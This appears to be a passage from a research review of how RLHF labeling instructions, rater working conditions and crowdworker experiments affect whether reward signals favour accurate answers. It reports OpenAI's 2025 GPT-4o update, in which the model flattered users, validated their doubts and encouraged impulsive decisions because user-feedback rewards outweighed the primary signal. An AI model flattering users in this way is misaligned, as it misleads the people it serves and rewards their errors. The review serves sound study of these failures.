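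The resulting reward model made three confident mistakes on a separate set of test comparisons, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. The worst mistake was on a question about how US presidential elections work. The model scored "I don't know" far below a detailed answer that gave the number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. Unchecked labels could produce this preference, but Bai and colleagues offer another explanation. The reward model had been trained only on text written by models, while researchers had written the misleading answer by hand. The team hoped that methods independent of human feedback could help with honesty, since many sources of truth do not depend on human judgment.

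### Separate questions about truth

A developer can also ask about truth separately from preference. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind did this with Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web and show raters a passage supporting its answer. Before choosing the best of several answers, raters judged whether each one was plausible, meaning reasonable, on topic and possibly true. If an answer came with a passage from the web, they also judged whether the passage convinced them that the answer was correct. If it came without one, they judged whether facts from the internet could support it.

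In a second task, raters tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and then recorded whether it did. The 23 rules included "Only make statements that could plausibly be true". Other rules barred Sparrow from claiming to have taken real-world actions, such as sending an email, and from endorsing conspiracy theories. Glaese and colleagues wrote the correctness rules to cover errors that raters might not otherwise penalize.

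These separate judgments became part of the training signal. Sparrow's preference reward model learned to predict which answer raters would choose and whether they would find an answer supported and plausible. A second reward model predicted whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and training used the scores from both. InstructGPT's labelers also marked specific defects, such as harmful advice, but Chalkidis found no mention of those marks being used in any special way to train the reward model.

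Plausibility and support are weaker requirements than truth. Glaese and colleagues did not ask raters to decide whether an answer was correct or to check it against outside sources, and they stress that supported answers can be false. The wrong date 1911 is plausible for a small-town bridge, and a web page that repeated the mistake would support it. The developers had not blocked web forums from the search results, and Sparrow often found convincing results to back its answers on medical and financial topics, even where the rules told it not to give advice.

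Raters judged 78% of the best model's answers with evidence to be both plausible and supported. In a separate small study, some of the researchers fact-checked Sparrow's answers and found about 80% of them true or mostly true. The two figures come from different conversations, so their similarity does not show that raters approved the true answers. Many of the people who compared answers had never done the rule-breaking task, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that they sometimes unknowingly chose answers that broke the rules.

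### Instructions from 2025 and 2026

Large developers now publish little about how they collect labels, and Chalkidis found that they rarely specified which objective should take priority when two conflict. OpenAI described an order of priority for InstructGPT but not for GPT-4 or the later models in the survey, up to GPT-5.

Alibaba's labeling criteria for Qwen 2.5 listed truthfulness first, followed by helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and avoiding bias, but Chalkidis found no ranking among them. For Llama 2, Meta asked people who wrote example answers to make those answers truthful. When it asked people to compare answers, it focused on helpfulness and safety. It defined helpfulness as how well an answer met the user's request and gave the requested information, and didn't mention accuracy.

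Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated template from a company that supplies data for training AI, explicitly ranks helpfulness first, accuracy second and harmlessness third. InstructGPT's training instructions also rank helpfulness above truth. The template defines an accurate answer as one that includes all relevant information, so Answer B in the bridge example could lose marks for accuracy even though both of its sentences are true.

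The template could help expose false answers because it has labelers work on topics in their area of expertise and explain any trade-offs they make. A labeler who knowingly ranked the invented flood first would leave a written record of the reason. But the template is only an example for clients, and it does not show what instructions any of them used.

Researchers who build public datasets publish more of their instructions, and these differ widely on whether the labeler should apply any outside standard:

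- *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset of preferences from 3,603 people in five countries. Its creators asked participants to follow their own opinions instead of an external rubric.
- *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian dataset, had labelers rate answers for relevance and fluency and then pick the one they liked best overall. Some of its prompts have a single correct answer, but accuracy was not one of the two rated criteria.
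- *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had 16 labelers compare long research reports on four dimensions. The researchers set no fixed weights because they wanted to learn how people trade the dimensions off. Labelers gave a short reason for each choice.

The last of these projects encouraged labelers to spend an average of 10–15 minutes on each pair, and flagged any pair that took less than three. This discourages careless choices, but ten minutes is probably too short to read two research reports and check most of their claims. Citations are meant to make checking easier, but even experts can judge them lazily or by rules of thumb, according to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026). The paper also notes that projects often leave the criteria for a good answer vague, especially when the labelers are experts, and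 expect the reward model to learn them from the labels. It suggests giving labelers specific criteria for citations, or tools that show the relevant passage in the source.

### What a label is supposed to be

These instructions differ partly because the labels serve different purposes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. Under the *extension* model, labelers apply the judgment of the system's designers to cases the designers have no time to decide, and the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. Under the *evidence* model, a label gives the designers independent evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Under the *authority* model, labelers have a right to decide the matter because of who they are, for example a representative sample of the public.

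Coyne recommends the evidence model for factual accuracy. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine, which has an objective answer that designers are no better placed to know than labelers. The same reasoning applies to the bridge's opening date. Under the extension model, the right label would depend on what the designers believe about the date, and they have probably never looked it up. Under the authority model, a representative panel could vote for 1911 even though the bridge opened in 1909.

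A panel could help decide how a chatbot handles a fact. Coyne considers whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to discuss it. The question of who won has a factual answer, but Coyne recommends the authority model because the choice to decline raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

A developer might reply that its designers want true answers, so labelers who seek the truth are extending the designers' preferences. Coyne accepts this, but the developer should then choose labelers for their ability to establish the facts, not their resemblance to the designers. That would make the extension model much like the evidence model in practice.

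Treating a label as evidence affects how a developer should collect it. Coyne recommends choosing labelers with relevant expertise and asking them questions that draw on it, such as whether they think an answer is true. Coyne also considers it defensible to combine several labelers' judgments of a fact into one verdict, citing Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem supports majority voting when voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time. The labelers in the bridge example were not right that often when only 20% of them checked.

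Coyne classes InstructGPT as mainly an example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected labelers partly for agreeing with them. Coyne classes the work of Bai and colleagues and of Glaese and colleagues as evidence, because Bai's team let workers interpret the criteria themselves and Glaese's team asked them to detect specific violations. But a label is good evidence about a factual claim only if the labeler has some way of knowing whether the claim is true. If a worker prefers an answer with a dead link without clicking on it, the label gives evidence about which answer looks better but almost none about whether the link works. Lambert's instructions also produce evidence about the labeler's preferences.

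Coyne also criticizes instructions that don't make their purpose clear. InstructGPT's labelers had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but they might not have known whether to apply company policy, their own standards or those of the community. The resulting labels could mix all three. All 19 labelers who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but they could still have interpreted the instructions differently from one another.

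Coyne mainly recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities. For the school display, some people could judge the writing while others checked the history. The developer would still have to decide how far good writing can make up for an invented flood, and Coyne acknowledges that the proposal does not settle such conflicts. But the developer could make that decision deliberately and apply it consistently, whereas with a single preference label each labeler makes it, usually without recording it.

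### What the documents cannot show

Published instructions are weak evidence of what labelers actually did. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labelers to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise to make, but some labelers used a translation service to evaluate simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) adapted Bai and colleagues' instructions and tracked participants' mouse movements as they read a prompt and two answers. Mouse records can help show which parts of an answer a labeler read, but not whether the labeler knew that a claim was false.

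The published instructions may also differ from the guidance labelers used. Ouyang and colleagues answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, and Bai and colleagues discussed difficult cases with workers on Slack. Mercor's *Writing great instructions* warns that new people have trouble catching up when changes to the instructions are left in a Slack channel. It recommends numbering each version of the instructions and recording which version applied to each label. Without that record, a dataset can contain labels made under conflicting rules, with no way to separate them.

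The documents also don't show how much the wording matters. The flipped label in the bridge example follows from the rules, but real labelers might have ignored them or preferred the accurate answer anyway. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different instructions affect the labels and the trained model. In 2026, Coyne was still calling for research on how instructions affect labelers' judgments.

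The largest gap is the instructions that companies keep private. Chalkidis's survey can show that a developer has not published an order of priority, but not whether its labelers have one. Outsiders rely largely on leaked documents and workers' own accounts to learn the rules that commercial labelers work under today.

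## Reports from commercial rating work

### Three minutes and a quick web search

In July 2023 Bloomberg published the most detailed leak so far about how Google's labelers work. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, interviewed six contract workers and quoted the instructions for rating answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The raters worked for outside firms such as Appen and Accenture, some for as little as $14 an hour, and sometimes had as little as three minutes to audit an answer.

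Google required the raters to make sure that answers did not contain "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information", judging from what they already knew or a quick web search. Its guidelines for assessing helpfulness also included the sentence "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check".

A quick search is enough for many questions. It would have exposed the error in one of the guidelines' examples, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" that dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. But the guidelines classified this error as minor in that context. In terms of the bridge example, a three-minute deadline reduces the share of labelers who check, while a rule that excuses small errors makes those who do check less likely to pick the true answer.

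The rule is defensible, since a full answer with one wrong date may serve the reader better than a vague one with no errors. Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist, told Alba that such errors were still troubling because they make a chatbot seem to give correct details when it doesn't.

Another example in the guidelines covered the evidence a rater could use to determine the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The shortest deadline in the documents was three minutes, though the deadline for dosage questions may have been longer. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* describes a task in which raters received a question, an answer, and several AI-written sentences with their sources. Google warned in its document that the AI-written text might misrepresent the evidence or add information not found in it. A rater would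 have to open the source to catch these errors.

Raters can catch some errors without checking a source. One model, asked for words made from the letters k, e, g, a, o, g and w, suggested "wagon" and then "woke" 42 times. Any rater would notice the repetition, but fewer would notice that the letters don't include the n in "wagon".

Google replied that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other qualities, and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. Unchecked facts would then be less of a problem, provided Google used the ratings only to measure those qualities. But one rater had to compare the helpfulness and relevance of two answers about the latest news on Florida's ban on gender-affirming care, and an inaccurate news summary is unlikely to be helpful.

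Ed Stackhouse, an Appen worker who had warned Congress that the pace of work could make Bard "dangerous", told Alba that an automated system flagged workers who took too long. Google disputed this and said that Appen was responsible for performance reviews.

Alba's evidence covers instructions and working conditions. It includes no count of how often raters approved false answers and does not link any of Bard's public answers to a particular rating. The raters could not have made that link, because they did not know where the answers came from or where their feedback went.

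### Rating answers on unfamiliar subjects

In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that Google had changed its rule for raters of Gemini, Bard's successor, on prompts outside their expertise. The raters worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes both versions of the rule. Under the old one, raters were to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" for it. The new one read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field.

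A rater with no scientific background could no longer skip a specialist cardiology question. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better qualified. Raters could still skip a task if the prompt or answer was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a consent form, according to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*.

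A Google spokesperson told Engadget that the new wording need not change Gemini's accuracy, because a rater who doesn't know the subject can still give useful feedback on things like formatting. Whether that is right depends on what Google does with the notes. Suppose one rater in five knows enough cardiology to judge a pair of answers and picks the accurate one 95% of the time, while the others go by style and pick it 30% of the time.

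| What happens to ratings from people who don't know the subject | Comparisons the accurate answer wins |
|---|---|
| They skip the task | 95% |
| They rate it, and every rating counts equally | 43% |
| They rate it, and Google uses their ratings only for style | 95% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same instruction could be harmless or could reverse the result. Google did not explain in its reply how it uses the notes. It pointed to its new FACTS Grounding benchmark, which tests whether a model's answers accurately reflect the material it is given. Such a benchmark can detect a model that misreads a document, but it does not measure how often raters approve false medical claims.

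The Guardian described similar work in September 2025. According to Tangermann's summary of the newspaper's report, *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, raters without special expertise had to verify answers on architecture, astrophysics and medicine. One rater was under pressure to work faster while handling material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She pictured someone who had just learned of the diagnosis "googling what I'm editing". Others described tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines.

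A survey suggests that these complaints extend beyond the few people who spoke to reporters. For the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. More than half of those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Eighty-seven percent of all respondents said they were regularly assigned tasks for which they had not been adequately trained.

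The union campaigns for these workers, and its survey covers data work in general, which includes rating search results. The union also concludes that workers' lack of control over their jobs leads to riskier AI systems, which a survey of workers can't establish. Labelers may choose correctly or incorrectly however much time they have, so measuring the error rate would require giving them questions with known answers and counting their mistakes.

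### What Google's reply leaves open

Google has given similar answers to these reports. It told Bloomberg in 2023 that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models". In 2024 it told Engadget that ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems are working, and it repeated this to the Guardian in 2025.

If Google uses these ratings only for measurement, the leaked rules are not evidence of what its reward models have learned, and they are much less useful as evidence about RLHF. But given the reply, Google could also be using the ratings in several other ways.

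In RLHF, labels affect the policy only through the reward model, so a company could train its reward model on every rating and still truthfully deny that the ratings have a direct effect. There is no proof that Google was drawing this distinction, though in its 2023 reply it also described the ratings as feedback "to improve these models".

Ratings used only for measurement can also affect what users get. If a company compares two versions of a chatbot and releases the one that raters prefer, the raters' mistakes help choose the model even though no rating has changed its parameters. This favors the same kinds of errors as training does, but much more weakly, because the raters are choosing between two finished models instead of shaping one over thousands of steps.

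Google's replies concern ratings, but some of these workers also rewrote answers. According to Deccan Herald, which summarised a WIRED report on the dismissal of more than 200 contract workers, their main task was to review and edit Gemini's answers to make them accurate and natural-sounding. Developers can train a model to imitate edited answers without using any ratings. The workers feared that Google was using them to build a system that would replace them, but their fear is not evidence of how Google used their edits.

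Google has separately reported training Gemini on human-preference data, but none of the news reports establishes whether that data includes the GlobalLogic raters' choices.

### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI has published an example in which measurement determined which model people used. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

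OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. The company's standard test results generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update based on the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision.

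The update also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A small calculation shows how an added reward can do this. Suppose the primary reward scores a correction 1 point above an answer that agrees with the user's mistake, while the reward from user feedback scores the agreeable answer 2 points higher. If user feedback has weight w and the primary reward has the rest, the correction's lead is:

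```
(1 − w) · 1 − w · 2 = 1 − 3w
```

The correction leads by 0.4 when the secondary reward has a weight of 20%, but the agreeable answer leads by 0.2 when that weight is 40%. Neither reward has changed, and the primary one still favors the correction.

OpenAI offered its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs reward to isolate its effect.

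The episode is weak evidence about paid labeling. People who press a thumbs-up button have no labeling instructions and no duty to check anything. They are rating answers to their own questions, which they may have asked because they didn't know the answers, and someone who has just described a business plan has a reason to enjoy hearing that it is brilliant. A paid labeler usually has no stake in a stranger's plan and can be told to penalize flattery. OpenAI did not say what made up its primary reward, but if paid labels contributed to it, labelers may have helped restrain the sycophancy.

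The failure OpenAI described also involved mostly flattery and emotional validation, rather than factual errors such as false dates or doses. The two can overlap, since a model that validates a user's doubts may endorse a false belief.

### Project Lily

By 2026 OpenAI was paying people to look for sycophancy, among other faults. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a September report for the news site 404 Media based on internal documents, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. For each task, the contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of answers.

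In the second stage, the labeler must decide what the user wanted before judging how well an answer provides it. The labeler does no fact-checking at this stage. One instruction guide defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent and gives "helpful and accurate assistance" in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

Accuracy is thus part of the definition, but contractors apparently do little to assess it. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), an account of Cox's findings, reports that the project flags obvious mistakes but does not otherwise grade accuracy, and infers that separate teams do. Flagging only obvious mistakes would miss errors such as a wrong opening date for a small-town bridge.

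If separate teams do check accuracy, this arrangement resembles the separate labels that Coyne recommends. A warm, natural answer with a wrong date could still rank higher if the accuracy team's judgment counted too little, or if that team never saw the answer.

Project Lily's contractors do check closely for one kind of falsehood. The chatbot must not claim human experience, for instance by beginning a sentence with "as a chef, I like to". A labeler can recognize that as false without looking anything up, so the rule is far easier to apply than a general demand for accuracy.

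The reviewers were also paid much more than the Bard raters, at more than $50 an hour according to Tech Times UK. Even so, one reviewer called the work "very rote" and complained that the rules constantly changed and often conflicted. Higher pay alone would not help a labeler choose between conflicting rules.

OpenAI's published response to Cox addressed privacy but not accuracy. The company said it runs conversations through a model that removes personal information before contractors see them, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

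### Labelers who use AI, or don't try

A week later Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported on a wider group of OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand contractors. The projects' rules forbid contractors to use AI in their work. The ban extends to the writing tool Grammarly and AI translation for those who review other contractors' work. Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about this work said people had lost their jobs for breaking the rule, and one said it happened "all the time". Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

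Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

The ban matters for truthfulness because labelers who consult the same chatbot tend to share its mistakes, which makes their errors systematic. But a good chatbot may give the right date when the labeler doesn't know it, so a strict ban also removes a quick way of checking.

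The ban is hard to enforce. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and OpenAI tells them in its document not to rely on detection software. Most of these signs appear in written critiques, so a labeler who asked a chatbot which answer was better, waited a few minutes and then wrote the critique unaided would leave little trace. Fast work could equally mean that the labeler checked nothing.

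Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies. This person described choosing answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor did not name OpenAI as the company affected, and doubted that these choices made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too.

The arithmetic mostly supports that doubt. Suppose 80% of conscientious labelers prefer the true answer. If one labeler in ten chooses at random instead, the true answer wins 77% of comparisons. If that tenth always picks the false answer, the true answer still wins 72%. Even if reviewers caught no saboteurs, more than 37.5% of labelers would have to be saboteurs for the false answer to win most comparisons. A single saboteur could do more damage on a narrow subject where they supply most of the labels.

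## Experiments on which errors labelers notice

To measure how often labelers miss errors, researchers need answers with known errors. Some teams have checked a sample of model output for errors themselves, and others have had a model write falsehoods. Most of these experiments used online crowdworkers, who may be less experienced than a large developer's contractors. Many asked people to rate answers or mark errors, whereas reward models usually learn from choices between answers.

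### What lowers an overall score

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest taken from the original datasets. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error, including factual errors, repetition, poor formatting and refusals of reasonable requests. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

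Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of material in the prompt lowered it much less. Four types had no measurable effect, but they were the rarest, each occurring in less than 1% of texts. An honest "I don't know" can look much like a refusal, so labelers who scored this way might penalize it more than a wrong date.

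The overall scorers may have either missed factual errors or noticed and forgiven them. The regression can't distinguish these explanations because other crowdworkers marked the errors. Those crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors, which take more effort to check, than about refusals (0.64 versus 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Inconsistent marks tend to make a regression underestimate an error's effect, so the factual errors that crowdworkers could spot may have lowered scores somewhat more than the regression suggests, though errors that nobody spotted could not have lowered them at all.

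As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that the model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rated it below the other text in the pair more than 97% of the time, so nearly all were paying attention. But they also marked the mismatched texts as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A recipe, for example, can be correct even if the prompt asked for something else. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and then judge each type of error in light of it. If so, the separate accuracy labels that Coyne recommends could partly reflect the labeler's general opinion of the answer.

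### Confident wording

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to be cautious and uncertain ("as if you are unfamiliar with the topic"), to be authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. The models produced 1,500 answers, including some with no style instruction. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the authors checked 300 answers for each type of error to estimate the true rates. The following figures leave out refusals.

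| Style of answer | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Answers with a factual error, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors as the wording of answers became more assertive, while the authors found more. Crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the authors' rate in cautious answers, but at about one eleventh of it in assertive ones. The complexity of the wording mattered less. Crowdworkers reported errors in 5.1% of simply worded answers and 4.4% of complex ones, while the authors found errors in 25.0% and 18.6%.

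These crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took them less than three minutes. In that time they had to read the prompt and both answers and check each answer for seven types of error. Telling labelers to check facts evidently does not ensure that they find the errors, at least when they work that fast.

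The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The authors served as their own experts and acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. They checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their rate for assertive answers represents about 14 errors, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so tone was not the only difference. The models date from 2023, and current models may make errors that are harder to spot.

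Answers that seemed more assertive also received higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. This may be because good answers come across as more assertive. But when the hidden instructions changed the style, cautious answers received the lowest scores and assertive ones scored slightly above the baseline, which suggests that style itself has some effect.

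Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, isolated the effect of tone more cleanly. They showed each of 800 crowdworkers an image with a short scenario, a model's moral verdict, and the model's reasoning. They inserted errors into some of the reasoning and varied how confident it sounded by using either words such as "perhaps" or phrases such as "it is evident that". Each worker then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

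Participants reported an error in 69% of the cases with a planted contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with an important step left out. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the cases with sound reasoning. Compared with neutral wording, confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by 39%, enough to lower a two-in-three chance to about 55%. It did not change how much participants said they trusted the system.

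People who agreed with the model's verdict also tended to report fewer errors in its reasoning, though noticing an error could equally have reduced their agreement. The verdicts were moral judgments rather than factual answers. The experiment also asked people directly about errors, whereas someone who is only choosing the better answer has less reason to look for them.

### Length

Longer answers can also hide errors. In *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, factual accuracy and quality of English. The study had 377 crowdworkers judge 5,280 comparisons between pairs of answers, and 20 people with master's degrees judge a sample of 200.

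Wu and Aji turned these choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one version should beat the other:

```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))
```

Their ratings imply the following results, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Comparison | Correct answer wins, crowdworkers | Correct answer wins, people with master's degrees |
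|---|---|---|
| Correct answer against one minor error, both about 100 words | 52% | 54% |
| Correct answer against several major errors, both about 100 words | 59% | 83% |
| Correct answer of about 50 words against several major errors in about 100 words | 42% | 69% |

In the bridge example, the false answer could score higher only if labelers who did not check picked the true one less than half the time. In this study, crowdworkers picked the true answer more often when both answers were equally long, but the false one more often when it was twice as long. Whether unchecked labels favor false answers therefore depends partly on other differences between the true and false answers.

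Some of the major errors were absurd. One answer recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress and practicing "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Any crowdworkers who chose at random would have pushed every result towards 50%, which might explain why the correct answer won only 59% of the equal-length comparisons. But random choices can't explain the 42% result, because a result below 50% requires an actual preference for the longer answer.

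Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found a similar effect on what people believed. Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Participants read answers to exam or trivia questions, each with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. When they left the explanations unaltered, people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

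Labelers may therefore prefer a padded answer both because they value the extra detail and because they think the answer is more likely to be true. Hosking and colleagues found that their crowdworkers liked longer texts only until repetition became a problem.

### Expertise

The people with master's degrees in Wu and Aji's study were much better than crowdworkers at rejecting major errors, but hardly better at spotting a single minor one, such as an invented name or a wrong number. They were not specialists in the questions' subjects, and they spent about two minutes on each comparison. Their results are also much less precise than the crowdworkers', because a given version of the answers appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

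Asking people about their expertise can fail to identify the more capable labelers. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who said they had expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who did not. A small pilot group of local students with relevant expertise reached 80.8%. The paper suggests that the recruitment platform's description of English expertise did not make clear that it meant linguistics.

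Labelers who pass a qualification test can still mark errors incorrectly. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers reviewed 108 passages that crowdworkers who had passed such a test marked as errors in machine-generated text. They judged only 45.3% of the marks correct. The study covered false alarms and mislabeled errors as well as missed ones, and the researchers used their own judgments as the standard.

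In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowdworkers repeated text-classification tasks from published research. Language models agreed with the original studies' human labelers more often than these crowdworkers did. This is evidence against treating crowdworkers' labels as the standard for judging a model, although agreement does not establish accuracy and none of the tasks was fact-checking.

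People also miss errors that they could catch without outside knowledge, by comparing a summary closely with its source. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), reviewers checked possible errors that a language model had suggested in 500 summaries, all of which human annotators had labeled factually consistent with their source texts. They found inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries, about 26%.

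### Time

Some of Google's raters had as little as three minutes for an answer, but a search turned up no experiment that randomly gave labelers different time limits and measured factual accuracy. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue from psychology research that time pressure encourages snap judgments, but they do not test this on fact-checking.

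In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the correlation between how long people chose to spend judging a claim and their accuracy was only 0.099. Among people with no supporting evidence it was −0.180, so slower people did slightly worse. Park and colleagues similarly found that excluding the fastest responses did not materially change how many errors people detected.

The time people take on a claim is a poor proxy for the time they are allowed, because they may take longer when the claim is hard or when they stop to do something else. The people with no supporting evidence were mostly making educated guesses, which do not necessarily improve with more time. Extra time would probably help more if labelers used it to look something up, but these correlations do not test that.

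People without evidence had little confidence in their answers. Those given retrieved passages or AI explanations were more confident, and their confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. Letting unsure labelers decline to choose would not prevent these confident errors.

### Beliefs about the system

Dandekar and colleagues changed people's beliefs about an agent in a simulated driving experiment. One group watched a video of a car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely, while another watched it drift across lanes and crash. A control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

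People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the safe video did, although both groups chose from the same kinds of clips. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. Each group had 46 people after quality checks, and the analysis used only answers people gave with extreme confidence. The evidence is modest, and none of it involves text or facts.

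In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write three versions of an answer to each of 54 questions, one true, one with a subtle falsehood and one with a blatant falsehood. In one set, "white" became "pale violet hue" in the subtle version and a brilliant neon green in the blatant one. The 419 participants each saw 18 answers. For about half of them, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

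| Type of falsehood | Recognized without the warning | Recognized with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 25% | 32% |
| Blatant | 48% | 57% |

Participants rated accuracy on a five-point scale, and two of the five points counted as recognizing a falsehood, so random ratings would have recognized 40% of falsehoods. Even with the warning, participants recognized fewer than 40% of subtle falsehoods. But the warning did not significantly lower their ratings of true answers, so it made them better at telling true answers from false ones.

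The warning had less effect on the feedback people gave. Nahar and colleagues let participants click "like" or "dislike" buttons, modeled on ChatGPT's, before rating accuracy. With the warning, participants disliked 31% of answers, up from 27%, but the share they liked did not change significantly. Overall, they liked 71% of the true answers, 52% of the subtle falsehoods and 34% of the blatant ones. A developer that trained only on likes would have gained little from the warning.

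In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), participants judged claims with AI help worded in eight different ways. The wording they liked most produced no reliable gain in accuracy.

### Changing only the instructions

The most direct test of labeling instructions would randomly assign labelers to different instructions, such as putting helpfulness first, putting truth first or checking every claim, while keeping pay and time limits the same. Labelers would compare pairs of answers in which researchers already know which claims are false, and the researchers would count how often each group chose the more accurate answer. A search of research papers found no such experiment, though one may exist. Without it, nobody can say how often a particular instruction causes or prevents a preference for the less accurate answer.

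Several experiments come close to testing how instructions affect the errors labelers notice. Nahar and colleagues changed only one line of text, a warning, and measured factual judgments. The warning raised recognition by about six percentage points for subtle falsehoods and nine for blatant ones. However, it gave participants no rule for choosing between answers, and they were acting as users, not labelers. Telling labelers to expect errors might have a similar effect, but instructing them to weigh truth against helpfulness differently could have a different one.

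Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately instead of picking the better answer overall. This did not significantly improve their evaluations. Their accuracy judgments gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with several major errors 955, which implies that the correct answer would win just 51% of the time. Asking about accuracy can't help much if labelers don't recognize errors or don't look for them.

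Hosking and colleagues also collected overall scores from the crowdworkers who had checked for a list of specific errors. Those scores were more closely related to the errors than the scores of people who had not seen the list. Drawing labelers' attention to errors can therefore make errors count for more in an overall judgment. But the crowdworkers with the list also had a longer task and instructions to look facts up, so the wording alone may not explain the difference. Their scores also reflected the errors they believed they had found, and they had missed many.

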